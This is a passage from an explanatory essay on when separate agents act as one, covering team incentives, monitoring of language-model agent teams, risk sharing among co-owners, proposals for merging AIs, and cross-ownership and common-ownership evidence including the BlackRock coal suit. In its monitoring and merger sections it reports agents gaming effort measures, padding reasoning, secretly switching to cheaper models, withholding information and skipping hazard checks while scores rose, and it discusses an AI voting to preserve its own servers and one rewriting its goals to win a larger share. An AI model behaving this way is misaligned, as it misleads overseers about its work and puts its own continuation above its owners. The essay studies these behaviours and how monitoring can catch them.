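In the full game, Sol and Opus cooperated more than selfish agents would. If both agents help, each gets 0.65 − k, where k is the fee for helping. An agent that stops helping while the other continues gets 0.5, so a selfish agent stops once the fee exceeds 0.15. If neither helps, each gets 0.35, so the team benefits from both helping until the fee reaches 0.30. Sol helped 98.9% of the time at a fee of 0.15, 70.0% at 0.30 and 4.4% at 0.40. A merged agent would behave similarly, but the game's official score is averaged over the team,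 which may have encouraged this behavior.

In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), players pay into a common pool over several rounds. If the pool misses a target, they may all lose their savings, a group penalty similar to Holmström's. When scripted partners made every contribution a loss, none of the five models tested stopped contributing altogether, and two kept paying after the outcome was already settled. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports the opposite tendency. In its games, contributions benefit everyone, whoever makes them, and reasoning models became free-riders. An agent's underlying model may therefore matter as much as the share it holds.

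A shared goal doesn't guarantee help either. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) describes agents told to maximise their group's total revenue. They could send each other useful information without losing anything, but some withheld it or sent it late. Larger shares probably wouldn't have fixed this, since the agents were already instructed to work for the whole group.

### Watching software agents work

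Holmström's theorem depends on nobody seeing who slacked. If the team can tell, it can fine the slacker and give the money to the others. The payments still add up to the output, so the team needs no outsider.

*Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* (2026) describes how an agent in a team of language models might slack by taking fewer reasoning steps, reading less of the background material, passing its work to others or leaving out notes they need. An operator can log most of this. But a log of how much computing an agent used doesn't show whether the agent used it well, and an agent rewarded for long reasoning could produce pages of useless reasoning.

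An agent might also secretly run a cheaper model. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026) studies an agent that chooses both a model and how much computing to spend on it, and is paid a fixed share of the result's value by the client. It finds that the agent switches models once its share passes a threshold. For example, if a cheap model costs 1 and produces 10, and a better one costs 3 and produces 15, the agent picks the better one when its share is above 40%. Two equal partners would both use the better model, but three would not. Holmström's theorem assumes that agents can cut their effort by tiny amounts, so a share can work perfectly well when they have only a few options.

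Someone could also compare an agent's answers with another agent's. In *Monitoring Hierarchies in Knowledge Production* (2026), an agent earns a bonus if its answer matches its neighbour's, and an agent that guesses matches half the time. If honest agents always match, a bonus of twice the cost of the work is enough. If their tasks differ so much that honest answers match only 75% of the time, the bonus has to be four times the cost, and an honest agent's average pay rises from two to three times the cost. Similar tasks make checking cheaper, but agents who all do the same task add nothing new.

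It is easy to run a second copy of a software agent and compare their answers, but two copies that take the same shortcut will also give matching answers. The comparison is useful only if at least one answer comes from someone with a reason to do the work properly.

Replaying the work with and without an agent's effort shows more directly what it achieved. Malenfant's experiments show why this can matter. When Muse Spark 1.1 revised its own instructions to raise the team's score, success rose from 22.2% to 100%, but the rate at which it paid to look up hazards fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. It had learned that the most attractive option was always the unsafe one. When Malenfant reversed this pattern, success fell to zero. Someone who saw only the original scores would have thought the agents were checking carefully.

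Malenfant then tried a method that replays each episode in versions that look identical but hide different hazards. An agent gets credit for a lookup only if it improved the result in every version. With instructions chosen this way, Muse and Opus kept looking up the hazards and succeeded whichever pattern applied. The method requires changing the hidden facts and running the episode again, which is possible in a game but not in a week of negotiations with a real customer. Even where replay is possible, paying each agent everything its work added can take more than the agents produced. If two agents produce 10 together and nothing separately, each has added 10, so paying both in full would take 20.

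Monitoring teammates can also interfere with the work. In *Bad Apples in the Kitchen* (Heo, Kim and Suh, 2026), teams of four language-model agents cooked soup in a video game, and some teams included an agent secretly instructed to misbehave. Teammates eventually named the culprit in at least 88% of episodes. The most damaging misbehavior was leaving ingredients on out-of-the-way tables, and only 31% of those episodes contained a message that both named the culprit and described the problem.

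Telling agents to identify whoever was causing trouble helped in this hardest case, but it cut the output of teams without a culprit by 37.5%. The teams could not fine or replace the culprit, and fines might have made the vigilance more worthwhile. A team would also lose less if a separate monitor kept watch while the others cooked.

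## When do co-owners want the same thing?

Selling shares weakens an owner's reason to work. Co-owners may also disagree about what their business should do, for example if one wants oil and another wants computing time. Under some conditions, they all favour the same plan despite these differences, even though each still cares only about itself.

### Owners who can trade the proceeds

Suppose A and B each own half of a company. It can pay out $100 today, or invest the money and pay out $120 in a year. A wants money now and B is saving for later, but both can borrow and lend at 10%.

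If the company invests, A can borrow $54.55 today against the $60 it will receive next year, more than the $50 from an immediate payout. B would get $60 next year, more than the $55 it would have from saving a $50 payout at 10%. Both therefore want the company to invest. If the investment returned only $108, both would prefer the immediate payout.

The plan with the highest market value gives every owner the most to spend, so the owners can agree on the plan without agreeing on what to buy. Economists call this Fisher separation, after Irving Fisher. It means two agents with unrelated goals can agree to have their manager maximise the company's market value.

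This depends on the markets the owners can use. If A had to pay 25% interest to borrow, its $60 next year would bring in only $48 today. A would then want the payout, while B would still want the investment.

Owners can also disagree when their company is powerful enough to set prices. Suppose A and B each own half of the only power station in town, and B buys 10 units of its electricity. Raising the price from $5 to $6 a unit adds $8 to the station's profit. A gains $4, while B gains $4 as an owner but loses $10 as a customer. In a competitive market they would not disagree about the price, because customers would leave a station that raised it.

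Some things that owners care about have no market. For example, an AI that runs on the company's own servers and can't move elsewhere may vote against selling them at any price, because it would no longer exist to benefit from a bigger dividend.

### Sharing risk like a single agent

Even owners who only want money can disagree about how much risk to take. An agent's risk tolerance is roughly the amount r at which it is indifferent between taking and refusing a 50-50 bet to win r or lose r/2. An agent with the exponential utility function −exp(−x/τ) has the same risk tolerance, τ, however rich it is.

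Suppose A has a tolerance of 10 and B a tolerance of 30, and they agree on the odds of every venture. A takes 25% of each result and B takes 75%. If a venture brings in x, A's utility is −exp(−0.25x/10) and B's is −exp(−0.75x/30). Both equal −exp(−x/40), so A and B rank all ventures in the same order as a single agent with a tolerance of 40 that owned everything.

Other splits don't have this effect. Take a venture whose result follows a normal distribution with a mean of 10 and a variance of 480. An agent with exponential utility values such a venture at its mean minus a risk discount, which equals the variance divided by twice the agent's risk tolerance.

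| Arrangement | Worth to A | Worth to B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A takes the whole venture | −14 | 0 | −14 |
| B takes the whole venture | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Equal shares | −1 | 3 | 2 |
| A takes 25%, B takes 75% | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| One agent with tolerance 40 | – | – | 4 |

If A and B held equal shares, A would vote against a venture that B wants. With a 25-75 split, both want it, and together they get everything a merged agent would. One can also pay the other a fixed sum without changing how either ranks the ventures, so they can negotiate payments separately from choosing ventures.

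Wilson (1968), in *The theory of syndicates*, studied groups that choose risks together and share the results. Pratt and Zeckhauser (1989), in *The Impact of Risk Sharing on Efficient Decision*, restate his findings for members who agree on the probabilities. The example works because A's and B's utility functions have the same shape. It would also work if all members had the same constant attitude to proportional gains and losses, each measured from their own base level of wealth. In all these groups, members can share every risk efficiently in fixed percentages, and the group acts as one agent whose risk tolerance is the sum of its members' tolerances.

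By Harsanyi's aggregation theorem, a group's utility function must be a weighted sum of its members' utility functions, plus a constant, if two conditions hold. The first is that the members and the group all maximise expected utility with the same probabilities. The second is that the group is indifferent between two options whenever every member is.

The second assumption means that the group's utility depends only on its members' utilities. A 50-50 lottery between two options gives each member an expected utility halfway between its utilities for the two options, and the same must be true of the group. Only a weighted sum of the members' utilities has this property for all possible lotteries.

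The theorem doesn't determine the weights. They don't affect the ranking in the 25-75 example, because A and B already have the same utility function over the venture's total result. In most groups the weights affect the ranking a lot, and each member wants a higher weight.

### What large companies' owners want

Smith (2004), in *Risk Sharing, Fiduciary Duty, and Corporate Risk Attitudes*, calculates how much risk shareholders want a company to take. A shareholder with risk tolerance τ and a fraction s of the shares wants the company to act as if its tolerance were τ/s. In the example, A wants a company tolerance of 10/0.25 = 40, and B wants 30/0.75 = 40. With equal shares, A would want 20 and B 60.

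Small shareholders in a large company want it to tolerate far more risk than they would themselves. Someone with a risk tolerance of $100,000 who holds $10,000 of stock in a $10 billion company owns a millionth of it, and so wants it to act as if its risk tolerance were $100 billion. Small shareholders with very different personal attitudes to risk may therefore still agree that the company should take almost any gamble that has a positive expected profit and is independent of their other risks.

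Managers are in a different position because their savings and careers may both depend on the company. Smith concludes that if shareholders keep no more than about 5% of their wealth in a company, its risk tolerance should be at least as large as its own value. Interviews with top executives typically produced risk tolerances of about a sixth of the book value of the company's equity. A manager with everything invested in the company might want a tolerance that low, which is one possible explanation for the gap.

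Maximising market value can also go wrong when nobody can hedge a risk by trading other securities. In one of Smith's examples, three shareholders own a gamble that pays $5 million or nothing with equal probability. After trading shares with each other, all three want the company to value the gamble at about $2.15 million, but its market price is only $1.80 million. A manager who went by the price would swap the gamble for a guaranteed $2 million, and all three owners would object. The price is lower because it reflects what one more share of the gamble is worth to people who already hold a lot of it, which is less than the average worth of the shares they have.

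If owners can't agree, they may have to vote. *Majority Voting and Corporate Control* (DeMarzo, 1993) analyses shareholder votes in markets where some risks can't be traded. If there is a production plan that no majority would vote to replace, it is almost always the plan that suits the largest shareholder best. If a board controls what shareholders vote on, shareholders outside the board have no influence on what the company produces.

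A vote gives a company a single objective by choosing the objective of one owner or a few. The other owners still receive their dividends, which is enough for an agent that only wants money. An AI that runs on the company's servers also depends on those servers, so it needs either a controlling stake or a contract that protects them.

### When a coin flip is the best deal

The simple results about sharing risk hold only when the agents' utility functions have matching shapes. Suppose A has the logarithmic utility function ln w and B has the exponential function −exp(−w), where w is the agent's own wealth. A's risk tolerance grows with its wealth while B's stays constant, so A should bear more and more of the risk as they get richer. Under an efficient contract, B's wealth rises by only 2.3 each time A's grows tenfold. An ordinary share, which pays the same percentage at every level of profit,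 can't produce this split.

Pratt and Zeckhauser proved that groups without matching utility functions behave in a way no single expected-utility maximiser would. From almost any starting position, such a group can find two gambles that it would reject separately but would accept if a coin toss decided between them. They compare this to a couple choosing where to go on holiday. Suppose A gets 10 points of enjoyment from the sea and 0 from the mountains, B has the opposite tastes, and each gets 4 from staying at home. Each would veto the other's choice, because staying at home is better for them than a holiday worth 0. A coin flip between sea and mountains gives each an expected 5, so both accept it.

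Dai's paperclip and staple AIs have the same problem in an extreme form, because each gains nothing from less than 60% of the universe. Suppose a successor that pursued the paperclip target would have an 80% chance of reaching it, one that pursued the staple target would have a 78% chance, and a war would leave each AI with a 30% chance of reaching its own target.

A successor that gives the two goals equal weight will make paperclips, so the staple AI gets nothing and prefers war. If they instead toss a fair coin and pursue the winner's goal, the paperclip AI has a 40% chance of success and the staple AI has a 39% chance, which is better for both than fighting.

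With a weight of about 0.494 on paperclips, the successor would be indifferent between the goals. It might be willing to toss the coin, but it would have no reason to, and any small change in the odds would make it choose one goal without tossing. From cases like this, Dai concluded that two rational AIs might agree to merge only into an agent that is irrational under standard decision theory. He thought this standard of rationality suited individuals better than agents that represent groups.

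The AIs can avoid the tie by tossing the coin before they build the successor, but the loser may then back out, since it would have a 30% chance of success if it went to war and none if it kept to the agreement. They can prevent this by first handing their resources to a machine that tosses the coin itself, or by finding someone who can enforce the result.

### Owners who disagree about the facts

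Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities. Agents with different probabilities can each expect to gain by betting against each other. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) works out the consequences for a machine with two owners.

In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each gets 30 units of utility from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

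A robot with fixed weights can't follow this plan. If Alice's weight is above two thirds, the robot gives her the whole cake whatever its colour, and if her weight is below one third, it gives the cake to Bob. In between, it cuts the cake in half.

To get the better result, the robot has to change the weights after it sees the cake. It multiplies each owner's starting weight by the probability that owner assigned to what the robot observed. If the weights start out equal and the cake is red, Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Alice now has 90% of the total weight, so she gets the whole cake.

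The same rule prevents bets that aren't worth making. If Alice were only 60% sure of red and Bob only 60% sure of green, the winner would have 60% of the weight after the robot saw the cake. That is below two thirds, so the robot would cut the cake in half. Both would prefer this, because the bet would be worth only 0.6 × 30 = 18 to each.

Critch and Russell proved that, for owners who keep their different beliefs, the robot's plan is Pareto optimal exactly when, at every step, it follows this rule and uses each owner's own beliefs to judge how well an action serves that owner. When the owners share the same beliefs, the rule reduces to Harsanyi's sum with fixed weights.

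Separate agents can get the same benefit from an ordinary bet. Alice and Bob could each own half of the cake and sign a contract that gives both halves to whoever guesses the colour. Critch and Russell suggest that making such bets explicit could help people negotiate contracts, as long as the parties still honour the contract after they know who has won. Bob would have no reason to honour it once he saw a red cake. Critch and Russell also hoped that a fairer way of sharing one AI system would make two nations less likely to race to build separate military ones.

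Critch and Russell's rule changes the outcome of Dai's other case, the locked safe. A merged AI that averaged its parents' beliefs would try neither code, but one that followed the rule would try both, because it would judge each code by the beliefs of the AI that proposed it.

This may not be an improvement. Suppose the AIs measure utility in the same units, both pay before either learns the result, and whoever has the right code keeps the contents. At most one code can be right, so together they get at most the contents, worth 3 utils. Spending the two dollars on something else would have brought them 2 utils each, or 4 in total. Each AI expects to gain from the plan, even though it is certain to leave them with less in total. The cautious merged AI avoids that loss.

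The disagreement is also a little strange, because Critch and Russell assume that the owners know each other's beliefs and have already adjusted their own in response. An AI that learns that an equally capable AI is 90% sure of a different code has good reason to doubt its own guess. If both AIs moved to the average of their beliefs, they would leave the safe alone whether or not they merged.

Some owners with different beliefs can still act as one ordinary agent. Suppose A and B both have logarithmic utility and will share $100. A thinks a coin has a 90% chance of landing heads, and B thinks it has a 10% chance. With equal weights, their efficient contract gives A $90 after heads and $10 after tails, and B gets the rest. They then agree about joint ventures, and judge them as a single agent with logarithmic utility would if it gave heads a 50% chance. Averaging their beliefs works well here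 because the contract already pays each of them more in the outcome it thinks is likelier.

Wilson believed that a group whose members have different beliefs could act like one agent only if each member's payoff in each situation was a linear function of the group's total. *The Theory of Syndicates and Linear Sharing Rules* (Amershi and Stoeckenius, 1983) showed that linear sharing is enough but isn't always necessary. It is necessary if the group can be divided into smaller syndicates in every possible way. Three agents may therefore be able to act as one even if two of them couldn't do so on their own, which would be a problem for AIs that planned to merge pair by pair.

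### Are merged agents too rigid?

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who used to work at OpenAI, doubts that agents would want to merge into a maximiser of a weighted sum of their utilities. In his example, Alice and Bob each have utility proportional to the amount of cake they get. Their successor, like that of the paperclip and thumbtack AIs, would give everything to whoever had the higher weight. With equal weights, every way of dividing the cake between them would score the same, so if serving one of them took even slightly more resources, the other would get all of it.

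Ngo thinks Alice and Bob might want their successor to value fairness between them, which a weighted sum of their own utilities can't include. They would also have to agree on the sum without being able to foresee every situation in which the successor will use it. And the successor has to learn what each of them wants, which gives both a reason to lie.

One reply was that Alice and Bob should be happy with the arrangement if their utilities are proportional to cake. Suppose a day's ingredients make 110 cakes for whoever is easier to serve that day or 100 for the other, and each is equally likely to be the easier one. If the successor always uses all the ingredients for the easier one, each gets 55 cakes a day on average. If it splits the ingredients evenly, each gets only 52.5. Ngo agreed that this holds for ideal bargainers but thought the arrangement would fail if the bargaining were even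 slightly less than ideal.

Another critic, using the same reasoning as Critch's theorem, argued that if Alice and Bob choose a merger that can't be improved for both, the merged agent maximises a weighted sum of their utilities, sometimes after a coin flip. Ngo replied that people often can't build such an agent without giving one of them too much power. A married couple might make more consistent decisions if one spouse decided everything and took full account of the other's wishes. The other spouse would refuse, because nothing would make the decider keep respecting those wishes. Both would rather keep some control and accept a few inconsistent decisions.

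Dai proposed that two AIs could watch each other build a successor, though the couple can't build a new person to run their household. Ngo accepted that this might work for AIs whose code contains an explicit utility function. It is less helpful for neural networks that nobody can interpret, because the builders wouldn't know what utility functions to add together. An AI could also cheat before the other checks its goals, by claiming that it gets very angry without cake to get a larger share, then modifying itself to make this true. A critic suggested relying on records of how each AI was trained, but Ngo thought it would be hard to tell a sincere change of goals from better concealment.

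He suggests that, instead of using a weighted sum, agents agree on a decision procedure that each does best by following honestly. In the simplest example, one person cuts a cake and the other chooses a piece. Suppose half the cake is chocolate and half is vanilla. The chocolate half is worth 80 to Alice and 20 to Bob, and the vanilla half is worth 20 to Alice and 80 to Bob. If Alice doesn't know Bob's tastes, she can protect herself by cutting two pieces that are each worth 50 to her. One piece is five eighths of the chocolate, and the other is the rest of the cake. Bob takes the second piece, which is worth 87.5 to him.

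Their total is 137.5, 14% less than the 160 they would have if a merged agent had given Alice all the chocolate and Bob all the vanilla. But neither has to believe anything the other says, and each is sure of getting at least half the cake by its own measure.

Ngo's wider proposal, coalitional agency, treats an agent as a coalition of smaller agents that keep their own goals. The smaller agents might use prediction markets to form beliefs, auctions to decide whose plan to carry out, and votes to settle which values the plans should serve. Ngo presents this as a half-formed idea and hasn't shown that the parts would work together. One advantage for agents with self-regarding goals is that they continue to exist as members and can defend their own interests.

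He also thinks that whether agents can merge depends more on how simple and readable their goals are than on whether they maximise expected utility. Companies can merge fairly easily because they come close to having one explicit goal, shareholder value. A democracy that wanted to join a powerful coalition would have more trouble, since its citizens might not want their current leader to hold the country's seat.

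## How far do stakes in a rival merge two agents' interests?

Two agents can keep separate businesses and still have a reason to care about each other's profits if each takes a stake in the other's business. Economists call this cross-shareholding. An outside investor who buys shares in both businesses creates a similar link, called common ownership.

### The profit weight

Suppose A and B each control one firm, and each gives the other a fraction k of its firm's profits. If the profits are P_A and P_B, A's income is

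(1 − k)·P_A + k·P_B = (1 − k)·(P_A + λ·P_B), with λ = k/(1 − k).

The factor (1 − k) at the front shrinks A's income by the same proportion whatever A does, so it doesn't affect A's choices. A acts as if it wanted to maximize its own firm's profit plus λ times its rival's. Economists call λ the profit weight. It is 0 if neither agent owns a share of the other's firm and 0.25 if they swap 20% stakes. If they swap half, it is 1, and each agent wants the same as a single owner of both firms would.

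A one-sided stake has a smaller effect. If A buys 20% of B's firm for cash and keeps all of its own, A gives its own profit full weight and B's a weight of 0.2. B owns no part of A's firm, so it still gives A's profit no weight.

In the prisoner's dilemma, A and B could agree before they play to give each other 40% of the points they earn. The payoffs after these transfers are as follows.

| A's choice | B's choice | A gets | B gets | Total |
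|---|---|---|---|---|
| cooperate | cooperate | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| defect | cooperate | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| cooperate | defect | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| defect | defect | 1 | 1 | 2 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 whatever it does. If B defects, A gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Cooperating is never worse for A, and a slightly larger swap makes it strictly better in both cases. The agents therefore get the merged agent's total of 6 with a profit weight of two thirds, well short of fully merging their interests.

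An agent cooperates when λ is larger than its own gain from defecting divided by the other's loss. If A defects against a cooperator, A gains 2 and B loses 3, so λ must exceed 2/3 for A to cooperate. If A defects against a defector, A gains 1 and B loses 4, so λ need only exceed 1/4, which takes a swap of more than 20%. Between 20% and 40%, one agent defecting while the other cooperates is stable. With a 30% swap, the defector gets 3.5 and the cooperator 1.5, both more than the 1 point each would get without a swap.

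An advantage of shares over the contracts A and B could sign is that the agents don't need to list the ways they might profit at each other's expense, because a swap makes all of them less attractive. When A discovered stalling, which gives it 4 points and B nothing, a contract that fined only defection didn't stop it. With a 40% swap, A would keep 60% of the 4 points, or 2.4, which is less than the 3 it gets by cooperating.

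### Learning agents that trade shares

In *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) calculate the largest share of their own reward that agents can keep while cooperation is still the best choice whatever the others do. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, an agent either defects and earns 1 point for itself, or cooperates and gives the other agent 3. If an agent keeps a fraction s of its own points and receives a fraction 1 − s of the other's, it gets s points by defecting and 3(1 − s) by cooperating, so it cooperates if s is below 3/4.

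Agents in larger groups have to give away more of their own rewards. Suppose a third agent joins, and cooperating still creates 3 points for the others in total. If everyone swaps equally, each agent holds only half of what the others give away, and it can keep at most 3/5 of its own reward. By the same arithmetic, each of ten agents could keep at most a quarter of its own reward.

Agents can keep much more of their own reward if they know who affects whom. Suppose the agents sit in a circle and each one's cooperation helps only the neighbour on its left. Each agent then has to give a quarter of its reward to the one neighbour who can help it, however large the circle is.

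Agents should swap only as much of their output as it takes to prevent the harm, because giving away output also weakens their incentive to work, as selling shares does for an owner. For the owner who worked alone, giving away 40% of the output would cut the surplus from 0.5 to 0.42.

The agents in this scheme only have to agree once, before the game starts, and they don't need to punish anyone or know each other's past. But it requires a currency that they all value equally and a way to bind them to the transfers.

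Learning agents don't necessarily find such a deal by themselves. Kölle, Matheis and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Participate through Trading of Reward Shares*, trained pairs of agents by trial and error on a prisoner's dilemma in which each gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 0 and the other gets −3. The researchers compared several rules for sharing:

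- Without sharing, both agents learned to defect, for a total of −4.
- When the program always split the total equally, both learned to cooperate, for a total of −2.
- When each agent chose at every step whether to share, with a split only if both agreed, both learned to defect again.
- When agents could swap shares in blocks of 50%, and kept them for later steps, they learned to cooperate. This took a long time, and at first they drifted towards defection.
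- With blocks of 10%, they also learned to cooperate, and settled at about 40% of their own reward and 60% of the other's.

The third rule failed because the agents made no lasting commitment. An agent whose partner offers to share and cooperates gets −1 by doing the same, but 0 by refusing to share and defecting. Under the trading rules, an agent that already held part of its partner's reward lost something by defecting, and it could not trade the shares back without its partner's consent.

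A swap of one third would have been enough in this game, since defecting always gains an agent 1 and loses the other 2. The agents that settled at 60% had given away nearly twice what they needed to. This didn't lower their payoffs, because the game deducted nothing for effort.

Kölle and colleagues also used the Cleanup game, in which apples grow only if someone cleans the river. One agent started in the river and the other near the apples. Without shares, neither learned to clean, and their total reward stayed very low. When the agents split their rewards equally, the one in the river became the cleaner and the other collected apples. In another version, each agent first chose what fraction of its own reward to keep, and both kept the larger of the two fractions, so neither had to share more than it chose to. They again divided the work, but their total reached only about 11 apples and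 may not have been stable.

Christoffersen and colleagues solved the same game with a contract that paid for each piece of waste removed. Whoever wrote the contract had to know that cleaning was useful. With shares, the agents learned this themselves, although they had only one partner to trade with and no prices to negotiate. Kölle and colleagues leave open whether agents can always find a stable allocation.

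### Two firms in a market

Stakes below a threshold achieve little in the prisoner's dilemma, but even a small stake has an effect in a market, where firms can adjust their output by any amount. Suppose two firms each choose how much of the same product to make, production costs nothing, and the price is a − Q, where Q is their total output.

Let A produce x and B produce y. If A makes one more small unit, it sells it at the price a − x − y. But the extra unit also lowers the price of everything already on sale. A counts this loss in full on its own x units and at weight λ on B's y units. It stops expanding when the two effects balance:

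a − x − y = x + λy.

B faces the same condition, so both produce the same amount, a/(3 + λ). With no stakes, each produces a/3. At λ = 1, each produces a/4, and together they produce a/2, the same as a monopolist would. The table shows the results for a = 12. The customers' gain is what the product is worth to them minus what they pay.

| Fraction swapped (k) | Profit weight (λ) | Output of each firm | Price | Joint profit | Customers' gain |
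|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 32.0 | 32.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 3.86 | 4.29 | 33.1 | 29.8 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 3.69 | 4.62 | 34.1 | 27.3 |
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 3.27 | 5.45 | 35.7 | 21.4 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 | 36.0 | 18.0 |

A full merger would raise the firms' joint profit by 4. A 20% swap achieves slightly more than half of that gain, and a 40% swap achieves over 90%. Two selfish firms could therefore get most of the gain from a merger while staying separate.

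Their customers lose more than the firms gain. With a 20% swap, the firms gain 2.1 and the customers lose 4.7. With a full merger, the firms gain 4 and the customers lose 14. In the prisoner's dilemma, nobody else was affected when A and B cooperated, so more cooperation was better. Here the firms' rivalry kept the price low, and a stake in the rival weakens that rivalry even if the owners never speak to each other.

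### Profits without control

So far each firm has had one owner in charge. Most large companies have many owners, who hold different portfolios and have different amounts of influence. Julio Rotemberg in 1984, and Daniel O'Brien and Steven Salop in 2000, extended the profit weight to this case. Let β_iA be the fraction of firm A's profits that goes to owner i, and let γ_iA be the weight that A's manager gives to owner i's wishes. If the manager maximises this weighted sum of the owners' incomes, the weight on B's profits is

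λ_AB = (Σ_i γ_iA·β_iB) / (Σ_i γ_iA·β_iA).

The numerator measures how much the people who control A gain from B's profits, and the denominator measures how much they gain from A's profits. If one owner has all the control over A and owns 1 − k of A and k of B, the formula reduces to k/(1 − k). In the simplest version, which goes back to Rotemberg, each owner's influence is proportional to its shares. O'Brien and Salop stressed that an owner's control can be out of proportion to its claim on profits.

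This makes a great difference. Suppose an investment fund owns 20% of both A and B, and a different founder owns the other 80% of each. If influence is proportional to shares, the formula gives

(0.2 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) ≈ 0.06.

If the founders hold all the votes, the fund has no influence and λ is 0. But if the other 80% of each firm belongs to millions of tiny shareholders, their squared shares sum to nearly zero and λ is close to 1. The firms would then act almost as if the fund, with a fifth of the shares, owned both.

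That last result seems too strong. The small shareholders own most of A, and nearly all of them may own no shares in B. A manager who gave up A's profits to help B would disappoint 80% of A's owners, and a bidder could offer to buy them out and run A for A's profit alone. An estimate of λ from shareholdings therefore depends heavily on an assumption about influence that the shareholdings can't confirm.

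### Do airlines with the same owners charge more?

Economists have argued about whether common ownership raises prices in practice, and much of the argument concerns American airlines. Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2018), in *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*, compared ticket prices on the same route over time as the common ownership of the airlines flying it changed. Higher levels of common ownership went with higher fares, and they concluded that common ownership has a hidden social cost in reduced competition. Tecu (2021), in *“Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership” at Seven Years*, describes the paper's first draft, from 2014, as potentially the first empirical evidence of such an effect.

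Azar and colleagues used a modified version of the standard measure of market concentration, which is the sum of the squares of the firms' market shares in percent. Two airlines with half of a route each score 50² + 50² = 5,000. For each airline, the modified measure adds the product of the two market shares and the weight the airline gives its rival's profit. If both weights are 0.4, this adds 2 × 50 × 50 × 0.4 = 2,000 points. American merger guidelines at the time presumed that an increase of more than 200 points in a concentrated market would enhance market power. Azar and colleagues calculated that common ownership added about ten times that threshold.

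The measure has a weakness, because it mixes ownership with market shares. Suppose a large airline cuts flights on a route and a smaller one gains customers as a result. Fares may rise because there are fewer seats, and the measure may rise because the market shares are more equal, even though no investor bought or sold stock. The researchers therefore also ran a test that used only the changes in ownership that occurred because two large asset managers combined. Conditions on particular air routes presumably didn't lead the managers to combine, so this test provides stronger evidence. It also found that fares rose with common ownership.

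The economists Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone re-examined the question and claimed that common ownership has no anticompetitive effects in the airline industry and that the earlier findings therefore should not inform policy. Azar and colleagues dispute this in a reply.

A later paper, *Revisiting the Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*, finds that fares rose with common ownership within the airline industry but fell when the airlines' owners also held more of other industries. This fits a theory in which an owner of everything has reasons to keep fares low, because cheaper flights leave travellers more to spend on hotels, restaurants and other things the owner sells. The paper also finds that fares were lower where the three largest index-fund managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, had more common ownership, and higher where other shareholders did.

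These studies don't settle whether a shareholder in several airlines makes flying more expensive. They do suggest that predicting an agent's interests requires knowing what else it owns besides its stake in a rival.

It is also unclear how an investor's interest would reach the people who set fares. A fund with thousands of holdings is unlikely to call an airline about one route. But shareholders approve managers' pay, and pay can change how hard a firm competes. Suppose each firm in the two-firm market paid its manager a bonus for every dollar by which its profit exceeded the rival's. The managers would then act on a λ of −1, each firm would produce 12/(3 − 1) = 6 units, and the price would fall to zero. Someone who owned both firms would vote against such a bonus, and might be content with managers who earn a flat salary and don't compete very hard. This would raise prices without anyone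 telling the managers to raise them.

### The coal lawsuit

In a pending American case, investors allegedly did give something like orders. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *Texas v. BlackRock, Inc*, eleven states led by Texas sued BlackRock, State Street and Vanguard in November 2024, accusing them of using their shares in coal producers to reduce coal output. Two more states had joined by January 2025.

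The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas' *Memorandum Opinion and Order on Motions to Dismiss* (2025) sets out the allegations. The three investors together own between about 25% and 34% of seven coal companies, and about 8% and 11% of two others. The states say that the investors joined climate initiatives, pressed coal companies to set targets for lower emissions, and voted against directors who hadn't disclosed enough about climate risks. Between 2019 and 2022, these companies' output fell by about 18% to 19%, and the average market price rose by about 21% to 25%. In one of the two markets at issue, privately held coal companies, in which the investors had no such stakes, increased their output over the same period.

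The investors asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that they were passive. The American statute on mergers and share purchases exempts people who buy shares solely for investment. In August 2025, the court largely refused to dismiss the case, because the exemption doesn't cover investors who use their votes or other pressure to reduce competition. It noted that the Supreme Court had once found a 23% stake large enough for a shareholder to influence a company harmfully. At this stage, the court had to assume that the allegations were true.

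Vanguard settled in February 2026. It denied breaking any law but agreed to pay $29.5 million and follow rules on passive investing for five years. Kelley Drye's *Vanguard Settles 13-State ESG Antitrust Suit* (2026) lists some of the rules. Vanguard may not use its shares to direct a company's business strategy, threaten to sell them to influence the company's conduct, or nominate directors. In the general formula, Vanguard keeps its β in each coal company but gives up much of its γ.

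BlackRock and State Street kept fighting the case, arguing that the law barred the states' claims for damages. The states replied that only Iowa and Nebraska were claiming damages on behalf of people who had bought from the coal companies indirectly, as MLex's *State plaintiffs oppose judgment in US ESG antitrust litigation* (2026) reported in April. In early November 2026, the judge narrowed the case but let Iowa and Nebraska continue with their claims on behalf of their electricity consumers, according to Jarvis (2026), in *BlackRock, State Street Get State AG Coal Suit Trimmed*. Koenig (2026), in *AG Flips May Expand Dem Coalitions, Imperil BlackRock Case*, reports that Democrats will take over as attorneys general in several states, including Texas, and that this could end the case before trial.

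The case doesn't cleanly test the profit weight, because the states claim both that the investors earned higher returns from higher coal prices and that concern about the climate moved them to act together. An investor who wanted less coal burned for the climate's sake would have voted the same way even with no stake in the rivals' profits. If the allegations are true, they show that minority shareholders can change what a whole industry produces, which matters for the γ in the formula. They are weaker evidence that the investors' financial interests alone would have led them to do so.

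### Stakes among AI companies

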